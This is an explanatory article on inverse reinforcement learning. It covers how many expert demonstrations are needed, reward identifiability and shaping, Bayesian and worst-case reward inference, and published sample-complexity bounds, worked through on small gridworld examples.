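# How many demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning needs, and what a good teacher changes

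## Inverse reinforcement learning and what counts as a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. It assumes that the agent seeks a high total score, and it tries to recover the reward function, the rule that scores situations or actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as starting from measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, together with a model of its environment. By convention, the observed agent is called the expert and the agent that infers the reward is called the learner (Arora and Doshi, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

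Sometimes the reward is interesting for its own sake. A biologist may want to model an animal, or a poker program may play better once it has estimated how much an opponent values money or enjoys certain hands. More often, an engineer wants a machine to acquire a skill that nobody can specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could write down the weights. Demonstrating a skill is easier than specifying it, but it takes an expert's time, so it matters how many demonstrations are needed.

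### A grid with six cells

Nearly all of this research describes the expert's world as a Markov decision process. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use one small enough to work through by hand:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | white, terminal | grey | white |
| Bottom | white | white | white |

The six cells are the states, and in each one the agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the state. In this grid every move succeeds, a move off the edge leaves the agent where it was, and reaching the top-left cell ends the episode. The start-state distribution gives the chance that an episode begins in each state. Here, episodes are equally likely to begin in any cell except the top-left one. "Markov" means that the next cell depends only on the present cell and the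 action, not on how the agent got there.

The agent collects a reward for each cell it occupies, including the first and the last. Brown and Niekum leave the rewards of the two colours open; for illustration, let a white cell score −1 and a grey cell −4. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Brown and Niekum set γ, the discount factor, to 0.9.

A policy assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there. The agent has two sensible routes from the top-right cell. The direct route crosses the grey cell and totals −1 − 0.9×4 − 0.81 = −5.41. The detour along the bottom row touches five white cells and totals −4.10, so the best policy takes it. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected discounted total from taking that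 action now and following the policy afterwards. At the top right, under the best policy, down has a Q-value of −4.10 and left has −5.41. Up and right each have −4.69, because the agent hits the wall and wastes a step.

The grid has six states, but its reward contains only two numbers, one per colour. IRL papers usually assume a similar structure and write the reward as R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists d known features of the state and w holds their weights. Here, a white cell has φ = (1, 0), the grey cell has φ = (0, 1), and w = (−1, −4). The reduction was much larger in Abbeel and Ng's experiments, where a grid of 16,384 cells had 64 features, each marking one block of the map. Brown and Niekum point out that features can be nonlinear functions of the state, so the weighted sum restricts the reward less than it seems to. Assuming that somebody has already listed the right features is more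 demanding.

The feature expectations of a policy, written μ, are the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

From the top right, the detour has feature expectations (4.10, 0) and the direct route has (1.81, 0.9). Multiplying these by the weights gives back the values −4.10 and −5.41. A policy's value is always w·μ, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. The best policy's feature expectations, averaged over the five possible starts, are (2.61, 0.20).

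### From behaviour back to reward

In the inverse problem, the learner isn't given w and has to infer it from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two take the expert's entire policy as input, and the third takes only a finite set of trajectories, which they call the more realistic case. In every case many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a method needs either a rule for picking one or a way to assign probabilities to several.

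A learner could also copy the expert's actions without learning a reward. This approach, behavioural cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy to the demonstrations, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as outputs. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare it with inverse reinforcement learning on a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no example to follow at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that infers that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that the demonstrations never covered.

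The same difference shows up on the grid if the grey patch moves from the top middle to the bottom middle. A cloned policy still goes down from the top right and along the bottom row, now through the grey cell, for a total of −6.53. A learner that has inferred the weights −1 and −4 plans a new route across the top row, for a total of −2.71.

Cloning has a further weakness even when the environment doesn't change. Small errors carry the robot into states that are rare in the expert's data, where it errs more, and the errors compound. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. One remedy, the DAGGER algorithm, lets the robot act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the robot visited, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. This works well on many tasks, but every label takes more of the expert's time.

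One reason to infer a reward is that it often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* made this argument, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats it. However, the learner must know or estimate the dynamics, and must solve a planning problem to turn its reward into actions. If the task never changes and the demonstrations cover it, cloning may well be easier.

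### A noisy expert and a Bayesian learner

Experts slip. If the learner took every action as proof that no other action was better, a single slip could rule out the true reward for good. The usual remedy is to assume an expert who chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, write the chance of action a in state s as

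P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/β)

where the sum runs over every available action b, and Q is the Q-value under the best policy for reward R. The temperature β sets how noisily the expert chooses. Near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action; at very high temperatures all actions become equally likely.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the standard model and calls it Boltzmann rationality. The formula above divides Q by β, but that paper and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiply Q by β, so a large β in those papers means a careful expert. Ramachandran and Amir's confidence parameter α is also the inverse of the temperature.

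To get from one action to a whole record, the learner multiplies the chances of the separate actions. Ramachandran and Amir state what this takes for granted: the expert is pursuing reward and not exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. Bayes' rule then turns the learner's prior belief in each candidate reward into a posterior belief, given demonstrations D:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / Σ P(D | R′) P(R′)

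where this sum runs over all the candidate rewards R′.

The learner considers two candidate rewards on the six-cell grid. The "costly grey" reward has weights (−1, −4), as before. The "colour-blind" reward has weights (−1, −1), so only the length of the route matters. The learner starts with 50% belief in each, sets β to 1, and sees the expert move down from the top-right cell.

| Action at top right | Q, costly grey | Chance, costly grey | Q, colour-blind | Chance, colour-blind |
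|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | −4.10 | 0.42 | −4.10 | 0.11 |
| Left | −5.41 | 0.11 | −2.71 | 0.45 |
| Up | −4.69 | 0.23 | −3.44 | 0.22 |
| Right | −4.69 | 0.23 | −3.44 | 0.22 |

The posterior belief that grey is costly is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.11), or about 79%. Moving down has the same Q-value under both rewards, so the evidence comes entirely from the alternatives. If the expert were indifferent to colour, it would have passed up a much better option. If the learner halves the temperature to 0.5, the same observation raises its belief to 94%, because a more careful expert would be less likely to pass up that option by accident. At a very high temperature, each action has a probability of about 25% under either reward, and the belief stays near 50%.

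The prior also matters when data are scarce. Ho and colleagues use a uniform prior, while Ramachandran and Amir suggest one concentrated near zero for problems in which most states carry negligible reward. The sum in Bayes' rule is easy to compute for two candidate rewards, but in real problems the reward weights vary continuously, so the learner cannot list them all. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, and averages the rewards it visits. Each step needs Q-values, so the algorithm keeps track of the current best policy and replans only when a step to a new reward changes it.

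### What to count

The worked update used one state-action pair, meaning a cell and the move the expert made there. A demonstration more commonly means a trajectory, the whole sequence of state-action pairs from a start state onwards. If the expert on the grid takes the best action at every step, one trajectory contains between one and four pairs, depending on where it starts, and its effect on a learner with a 50% prior and β = 1 varies just as much.

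| Start of the trajectory | State-action pairs in it | Belief in costly grey afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | 4 | 88% |
| Bottom right | 3 | 66% |
| Bottom middle | 2 | 60% |
| Grey cell | 1 | 59% |
| Bottom left | 1 | 50% |

Even within the four-pair trajectory, some moves provide much more evidence than others. The first raises the belief from 50% to 79%, and the next two raise it to 83% and then 88%. The last move, from the bottom left up to the terminal cell, adds no evidence because both candidates predict it equally well.

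The gap between the two units is much wider in larger problems. Abbeel and Ng's trajectories are in principle infinite, so they cut each one off once the remaining discounted reward is too small to matter. With their discount of 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, keeping that remainder below 0.1 takes 688 steps. Ten such demonstrations contain 6,880 pairs, but provide far fewer than 6,880 independent facts about the reward. Papers differ on which number they report. Brown and Niekum allow the size of a demonstration set to mean either pairs or trajectories, and use single pairs in one experiment and whole trajectories in another.

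The number of demonstrations needed also depends on who picks the starting state. Random demonstrations on the grid start at the top right one time in five, so a learner waits for five trajectories on average to see the most useful one. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts queries. In each query, the learner names an initial state and the expert supplies the trajectory from it. This learner can ask for the top-right cell straight away. Human teachers do not choose demonstrations at random either, so a count derived for random demonstrations may not apply to them.

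The largest unit of demonstration in use is a full policy. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh start from a known environment and the expert's optimal policy in it, and ask what reward would explain the pair. One such policy amounts to five state-action pairs on the six-cell grid, one for each cell where the expert has a choice, and would amount to 16,384 on Abbeel and Ng's grid. If the expert is noisy, no finite record determines the policy exactly, because the learner would have to observe each state repeatedly to measure how often the expert takes each action. A result that counts environments therefore can't be converted directly into a number of trajectories.

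These counts also assume a single expert, or several who want the same thing. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) drops that assumption and lets the true reward weights differ from one trajectory to the next. If twenty trajectories come from people with four different aims, there may be only five for learning each reward.

Samples of the environment should be counted separately from samples of the expert, because they record where an action led, whoever took it, rather than what the expert chose. A learner could find every wall of the six-cell grid by moving at random and still not know whether the expert minds grey. In Abbeel and Ng's large grid, each action fails 30% of the time and sends the agent in a random direction, and a learner could estimate that rate from random moves alone. Their guarantee on the number of demonstrations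 counts only expert trajectories. It assumes that the learner can also call a planning routine once per iteration to find the best policy for its current guess at the reward. If the dynamics are unknown and the learner has to plan by trial and error in a simulator, a method that needs only a handful of demonstrations may still need a very large number of environment samples.

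## Deciding what it means to recover the reward

No number of demonstrations singles out one reward function, so a planner has to decide what the demonstrations should establish before counting them. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert's behaviour without explaining it. The scale of the reward cannot be recovered either. With weights of (−2, −8) instead of (−1, −4), the penalty for every route across the six-cell grid would double and the expert would still take the detour. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, provided that the task never ends or always lasts equally long. The grid does not meet that condition. Adding 2 to every cell's reward makes white cells worth +1, so the best policy is to stay off the terminal cell for ever.

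In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh separate constant rewards and rescaling from a more troublesome case, in which two quite different rewards both make the observed behaviour optimal. Potential shaping produces such pairs at will. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

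where s′ is the next state. On every move the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path the intermediate potentials cancel, and every path from the same start shifts by the same amount.

Take a chain of three states, A, B and C, where the agent stops at C. From A it can step to B for a reward of −1 or jump straight to C for −3. From B it can only step to C, for another −1. Let γ be 0.9, and give A a potential of 2, B a potential of 5 and C a potential of 0. (A terminal state needs a potential of zero, or paths of different lengths would shift by different amounts.)

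| Move or path | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | −1 | −1 + 4.5 − 2 = 1.5 |
| Step from B to C | −1 | −1 + 0 − 5 = −6 |
| Jump from A to C | −3 | −3 + 0 − 2 = −5 |
| Total for two steps | −1.9 | −3.9 |
| Total for the jump | −3 | −5 |

The two steps beat the jump by 1.1 under either reward, so the expert behaves the same way. But a learner that settled on the shaped reward would conclude that the expert likes the first step and hates the second.

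The mistake can be harmless until the dynamics change. Suppose the learner stores its reward as one number per state and action, with 1.5 for stepping from A. If the way to B is then blocked, a step from A leaves the agent where it was. Under the original reward, the agent should jump, which earns −3, because stepping for ever would total −10. Under the stored reward, each failed step earns 1.5 and stepping for ever totals 15, so the agent keeps trying to step.

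This seems to contradict a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. But their result concerns rewards that depend on the next state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). With such a reward, a failed step would earn −1 + 1.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the agent would jump. A reward stored by state and action, by contrast, incorporates the old dynamics.

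### All the rewards that fit a policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. A policy is optimal when, in every state, the action it takes has a Q-value at least as high as any alternative. With a reward of the form w·φ(s), Q-values are linear in the weights, so each comparison becomes a linear inequality. Brown and Niekum write it as

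w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that the policy takes there and every alternative b. Here μ(s, a) stands for the feature expectations from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a plane through zero, which is to say in a half-space, and the compatible weights are the intersection of all these half-spaces. Brown and Niekum call this set the behavioural equivalence class of the policy. Ng and Russell also proved the result for a reward with a separate number for every state. In that version, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the present state's reward cancels, leaving a comparison of the expected values of the next states.

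On the six-cell grid, two inequalities define the class. At the top right the expert goes down instead of left, and comparing the feature expectations of those two routes shows that 2.29 times the white weight minus 0.9 times the grey weight cannot be negative. At the bottom left the expert goes up, which ends the episode sooner than bumping into a wall, so the white weight cannot be positive. The class is therefore a wedge in which white is zero or negative and grey is at least 2.54 times as bad as white. It contains the true weights (−1, −4) and also (−1, −100).

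A set of demonstrations also has a behavioural equivalence class, defined by the inequalities for the state-action pairs it contains. A trajectory from the bottom right shows only that white's weight is not positive and that grey's is no higher than white's, so the colour-blind weights (−1, −1) remain possible. A trajectory from the top right gives the same wedge as the whole policy. A teacher can therefore save effort by looking for a few demonstrations whose half-spaces reproduce the policy's full class.

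### Five possible targets

The least demanding aim is to earn as much reward as the expert does in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng guarantee this, but say that their algorithm may not find the true reward. The learner only has to match the expert's feature expectations, so it can succeed without identifying which features the expert cares about.

Next comes a reward with the same optimal policy in that environment. The natural measure here is policy loss, the true reward forgone by acting on the learned reward:

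loss = w* · (μ(π*) − μ(π̂))

where w* holds the true weights, π* is the expert's policy and π̂ is the policy that the learner derives from its own weights. Brown and Niekum state that any non-constant reward in the policy's equivalence class has a loss of zero. That is safe inside the wedge but not on its edge. With weights (0, −1), white cells cost nothing, so the expert's policy is optimal, but so is wandering over white cells for ever, at a true total of −10.

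A third target is the whole set of compatible rewards. It is harder to estimate than any one member, but it shows which rewards the demonstrations cannot rule out. A learner may instead need a reward that transfers, meaning that a policy optimized for it under new dynamics still does well under the expert's true reward. The most demanding target in common use is the true reward up to an added constant, which transfers to any dynamics. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier proof that exact transfer to any full-dimensional range of dynamics requires recovering the reward this precisely.

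| Target | Does more data from the same environment help? |
|---|---|
| Match the expert's value here | Yes |
| Find a reward with the same optimal policy here | Yes, until the demonstrations supply every inequality that matters |
| Describe all compatible rewards | Yes, but the set does not shrink to a single reward |
| Find a reward that transfers to new dynamics | In part; the rest of the error depends on how far the dynamics differ |
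| Find the reward up to a constant | No, unless features or other assumptions rule out shaping |

### What a noisy expert adds

An expert who never errs reveals only the order of the options. On the grid, such an expert always goes down from the top right, whether the alternative is slightly worse or much worse. A noisy expert also reveals how much better one option is than another. At a temperature of β = 1, the expert goes down about 3.7 times as often as left, and the logarithm of 3.7 is 1.31, the gap between the two Q-values. In general, the difference in Q-value between two actions is β times the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies.

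With only two colours, that is enough to recover both rewards. At the top right, down is worth 0.59 more than up, and the only difference between them is 0.59 of a white cell, so white must be worth −1. The difference of 1.31 between down and left then means that grey is worth −4. The learner must know β, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature would leave every frequency the same. More generally, uncertainty about how the expert errs makes the reward more ambiguous.

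When every state and action may have its own reward, even perfect knowledge of the frequencies falls short. Cao and colleagues analyse an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and whose Q-values therefore allow for future noise. They prove that the rewards behind a policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where P gives the chance of each next state, the sum runs over the next states, and v assigns an arbitrary number to each state. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With five states and four actions, the reward has 20 entries. The frequencies in each state must add up to one, so they supply only 15 independent facts, and five numbers remain free, one per state.

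*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this limit comes from the model, not from any particular estimator. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describe the limit in terms of sensitivity. If a small change to the reward in some direction leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, no number of trajectories from the same dynamics can measure the reward in that direction. Reward shaping and changes to the reward of an unreachable state are two such directions.

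Assumptions can resolve the remaining ambiguity in the reward without more data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an assumption that van der Laan and colleagues proposed in 2026, that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. This identifies the reward exactly, but if the assumption is false, the learner gets a precise wrong answer and cannot detect the error from the demonstrations.

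### Why a second environment helps

An expert with the same reward but different dynamics provides evidence that the first expert could not. When the way from A to B is blocked, the expert jumps, but an agent optimizing the stored reward would keep pushing forever. One demonstration from the blocked chain therefore rules out the stored reward, which is consistent with any number of demonstrations from the open chain.

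Cao and colleagues generalize this. The true reward must fit the formula above in both environments, each with its own dynamics and v. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for every state and action, with two unknowns for every state. If the equations are varied enough, they determine the reward up to a constant. Changing the discount factor instead of the dynamics can also work, because it alters how the expert weighs immediate rewards against later ones.

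Rolland, Viano and colleagues, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), give a test that a planner can run before collecting any demonstrations. The test uses a matrix form of the equations, built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix (its number of independent columns) is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is one short of 2|S| because the constant remains undetermined. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. A 100-cell grid also met the condition with two versions of the dynamics, one in which moves went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time and one in which they did so 20% of the time.

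Some environments fail the test however many experts the learner watches. If part of the state, like the wind or a market shock, changes regardless of what anyone does, a bonus for a north wind doesn't change any decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that such a variable always prevents full recovery of the reward. In their model of a firm's investment decisions, with 400 states, the rank was 552, but identification needed 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features removed the problem.

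Full recovery may not be necessary, since a bonus that affects no decision is also harmless in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues also show that a reward learned from two environments transfers to a particular third exactly when watching an expert there would add no new constraint. In a windy grid, four experts in different winds gave as much information as any larger number. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it produced the right policy under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced.

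All these results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank test can be badly misleading when the learner doesn't. Their example has two states, and the expert wants to be in the second. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and a tiny effect in the other. The rank condition holds as long as that tiny effect isn't zero. Yet the exact opposite of the true reward fits the expert in the first environment perfectly and the expert in the second almost perfectly, because neither can do much to reach the state it prefers. In a third environment, where actions matter, the reversed reward causes a policy loss of about 4.81.

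They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The rewards that one environment cannot tell apart form a flat subspace, and the useful quantity is the tilt between the subspaces of the two environments. Mathematicians call the relevant measure the second principal angle; the first is always zero here, because both subspaces contain the constants. If each expert falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward, the policy loss under any new dynamics is at most

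ε = ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2))

where θ is the second principal angle and C depends on the problem. At small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. In their experiments with winds from the north and east, stronger winds widened the angle and improved transfer.

The bound is too loose to plan with. For the usual form of noise, it contains the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), which for four actions and γ = 0.9 is 4¹², or about 17 million. The experiments used between a thousand and a million demonstrations per expert. For a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee transfer only to similar dynamics. Part of that error bound depends only on the difference in dynamics, so extra demonstrations do not reduce that part.

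### Choosing a reward when several remain

Often there is only one environment, and the learner must still choose a reward. Ng and Russell originally chose the compatible reward under which the expert's policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This rules out the all-zero reward, but the expert's true reward may not have a wide margin. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli classify methods that accept any compatible reward as best-case methods, because they work well only if the chosen reward happens to be right. The alternatives are to guard against the worst compatible reward or to average over all compatible rewards.

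Averaging needs a prior, and the obvious choice, a uniform prior, isn't necessarily neutral. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies much more likely than others before any demonstrations are seen. The same happens on the six-cell grid with a uniform prior over the two weights. Half the prior probability is on positive white weights, under which nobody would want the episode to end, and only about 5% is on the wedge in which the expert takes the detour.

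Their remedy is a prior that gives every policy equal weight in the expert's environment. The best policy on average is the one that is optimal for the centroid, the mean of the compatible rewards under that prior. For an expert who never errs, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. For the randomness-seeking expert, it is log π(a|s). A few random demonstrations can be enough to compute the centroid for the error-free expert, since the learner only has to see each state that the expert visits. If p is the chance that a trajectory reaches the rarest of these states, ln(|S|/δ)/p trajectories suffice with probability 1 − δ. On the six-cell grid, p is 0.2, so 24 trajectories give 95% confidence.

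Planning with the centroid reproduces optimal behaviour in the original environment. In other environments it makes the agent repeat the expert's actions as far as it can, as it did in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with reversed direction controls. If the grey patch on the six-cell grid moved to the bottom row, the centroid would send the agent through it, just as cloning did, because the centroid contains no information about colour. (This assumes that the expert stays in the terminal cell and keeps collecting a reward of 1.) The learner that avoided the patch could do so because someone had specified colour as the relevant feature.

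Lazzati and Metelli take the worst-case approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). The user first states what the reward is for and how to measure failure. The learner then picks the output whose largest possible loss, over all rewards compatible with the demonstrations, is smallest. If the required output is a reward, the best choice may be incompatible with the demonstrations, much as the centre of a ring lies in its hole. In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli warn that planning for the worst case can be too cautious and hard to compute. But it also gives the size of the remaining risk, which they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task.

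Their worked example concerns Alice, who likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The learner estimates how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39, but after six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, any value from −0.62 to 1.02 is still possible. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes both negative and positive values, so the learner cannot yet tell which policy Alice prefers.

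## How many random demonstrations the worst case requires

The oldest guarantee covers the least demanding target, a policy that earns nearly as much as the expert's in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm finds such a policy by matching the expert's feature expectations, whether or not it recovers the true reward weights w*. The policy loss is w*·(μ_E − μ), where μ_E and μ are the feature expectations of the expert and the learner. For any w* whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the loss is at most the distance between μ_E and μ, so a learner that brings μ within ε of μ_E loses at most ε.

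Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin. It then plans for those weights and adds the resulting policy to its list. Once the margin falls below ε, it mixes the policies on the list, picking one at random at the start of each episode, so that the average feature expectations come close to the expert's.

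The demonstrations serve only to estimate μ_E, which the learner does by averaging the discounted feature totals of m trajectories. Abbeel and Ng proved that random demonstrations suffice, with probability 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2d/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2d/δ)

For 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives 200,000 × 5.99, or about 1.2 million trajectories.

### Why 1.2 million is a poor forecast

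The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers can stray from its true mean. A feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total over a trajectory lies between 0 and 10. Hoeffding's inequality allows for totals that jump between those extremes from one trajectory to the next, although a competent expert's totals usually vary much less. The proof also allows for every feature estimate to be wrong by the maximum amount at once, so it keeps the combined error small enough by requiring each estimate to be within 0.016 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 10. An error limit of 0.1 is also strict, since it is 1% of the largest possible total. Raising the limit to 10% lowers the count to about 12,000.

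On the six-cell grid, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the same accuracy and confidence give a count of about 175,000 trajectories. Yet 24 would be enough, because they cover every starting cell with 95% confidence, and a learner that knows the map can then calculate the feature expectations exactly.

Abbeel and Ng's own experiments show a similar gap. For their large grids, with 64 features, the formula gives about 10 million trajectories as the number needed to limit the loss to 1% of the largest possible total. In the experiments, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance, and it needed even fewer when it knew in advance which features mattered. A learner that copied the expert in states it had seen demonstrated and moved at random elsewhere needed far more.

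They also taught a simulated car five driving styles, including one that hit as many other cars as possible, from one two-minute drive per style. Recording 1.2 million such drives would take 40,000 hours. This evidence is weaker because nobody had specified a true reward to measure the loss against, and a person chose each final policy by inspection. Even so, the feature expectations were close. For the collision-seeking style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy.

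The bound of 1.2 million demonstrations is sufficient for the hardest problem of that size, and most problems need far fewer. A planner who treats it as a requirement may abandon a task that a handful of demonstrations could teach. But the bound is optimistic in assuming that the listed features capture the reward. If they leave something out, the possible loss grows in proportion to the omission, and more demonstrations do not reduce that loss.

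The factor d in front of the logarithm is unnecessary. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved that 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2d/δ) trajectories suffice, where ε′ is at most a third of ε. They bound the largest error in any single feature, which is enough because the weights add up to 1. With 10 features the gain is small, since dividing ε by three multiplies the count by nine. Their theorem also assumes that the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad. If it doesn't, each feature must appear twice, once with its sign reversed, along with one feature that is always zero.

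| Number of features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire, signs known | Syed and Schapire, signs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 million | 1.08 million | 1.21 million |
| 100 | 16.6 million | 1.49 million | 1.62 million |

Syed and Schapire believed, after consulting Abbeel, that the better count also holds for the 2004 algorithm. Their own algorithm adds the ability to beat the expert. It treats learning as a game against an opponent who picks the weights that make the learner look worst. If some policy collects more of every good feature than the expert, that policy is better whatever the weights are, and the learner can choose it. The method also works without demonstrations, returning the policy with the best worst-case value.

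### Recovering every compatible reward

Some learners need the full set of compatible rewards. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any algorithm there is a problem on which it needs a number of samples of at least the order of

H³SA/ε² · (ln(1/δ) + S)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the chance of failure. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and both the rewards and the dynamics may change from step to step. The error ε is a distance between the true set of rewards and the estimated one. Every reward in either set must have a counterpart in the other that is within ε of it for every state, action and step.

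Each sample in this result is a single query rather than a trajectory. The learner names a state, an action and a step, and receives one randomly drawn next state and the expert's action in the named state at that step. With H = 10 steps, S = 100 states and A = 4 actions, there are 4,000 combinations to query. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10,300 queries per combination, or 41 million in all. This estimate is coarse, because an error of 1 is half the range of the rewards. Reducing the error to 0.1 would require 100 times as many queries.

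These figures leave out the constants, which make a large difference. The theorem covers only episodes of at least 12 steps and values of δ up to 1/32. With H = 12 and δ = 1/32, and the other values as before, the formula gives about 72 million queries, but the proven minimum with the constants included is only about 14,700. Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple algorithm that queries every combination equally often, and their guarantee for it on the same problem requires about 3.7 billion queries. The formula is useful for predicting how the number of queries grows (doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it), but not for estimating how many a particular problem needs.

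The 41 million queries all go into learning the dynamics, because the formula assumes a learner that already knows the expert's policy. The figure therefore doesn't measure the expert's effort. Metelli and colleagues give a separate count for learning the policy, which depends on π_min, the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert takes any action.

| What the learner has to find out | Order of the count | Value in the example, before constants |
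|---|---|---|
| Where each action leads | H³SA/ε² · (ln(1/δ) + S) | 41 million |
| Which actions the expert takes, if the rarest has a probability of 10% | SH · ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − π_min)) | 28,000 |
| Which action the expert takes, if there is only one per state and step | SH | 1,000 |

Watching the expert accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. Its share does not depend on ε, because this model assumes the expert takes only optimal actions. The learner therefore needs to know whether the expert ever takes a given action, but not how often.

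If the learner already knows the dynamics, for example from an accurate map or simulator, the 41 million figure no longer applies. Random demonstrations then only need to cover every state, which takes ln(S/δ)/p trajectories by Lazzati and Metelli's formula. The probability that N trajectories all miss a given state is at most (1 − p)^N, and the formula makes N large enough to keep the sum of these probabilities over all S states below δ. With 100 states, the rarest of which appears in 1% of trajectories, 95% confidence takes about 760 trajectories. This assumes that the expert never errs and always acts the same way in a given state.

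Restricting which rewards are allowed can make the set harder to estimate. Suppose that going left leads to a garden 50.1% of the time and to a swamp otherwise, while going right leads to each half the time. An expert who goes left must like the garden at least as much as the swamp. A learner that estimates 49.9% instead of 50.1% draws the opposite conclusion. A small bonus for going left can offset this error if rewards may depend on the action. But many IRL methods let rewards depend only on the state, and then an arbitrarily small error in the estimated dynamics can change the estimated set a great deal.

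### Problems that look alike

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an easier problem, where the learner only has to find one reward that makes the expert's policy uniquely optimal. They assume that some reward makes the expert's action better than the alternatives by a fixed margin in every state. They show that the number of samples must still grow at least as fast as S log S, where S is the number of states. For 100 states, that is about 460, ignoring constants.

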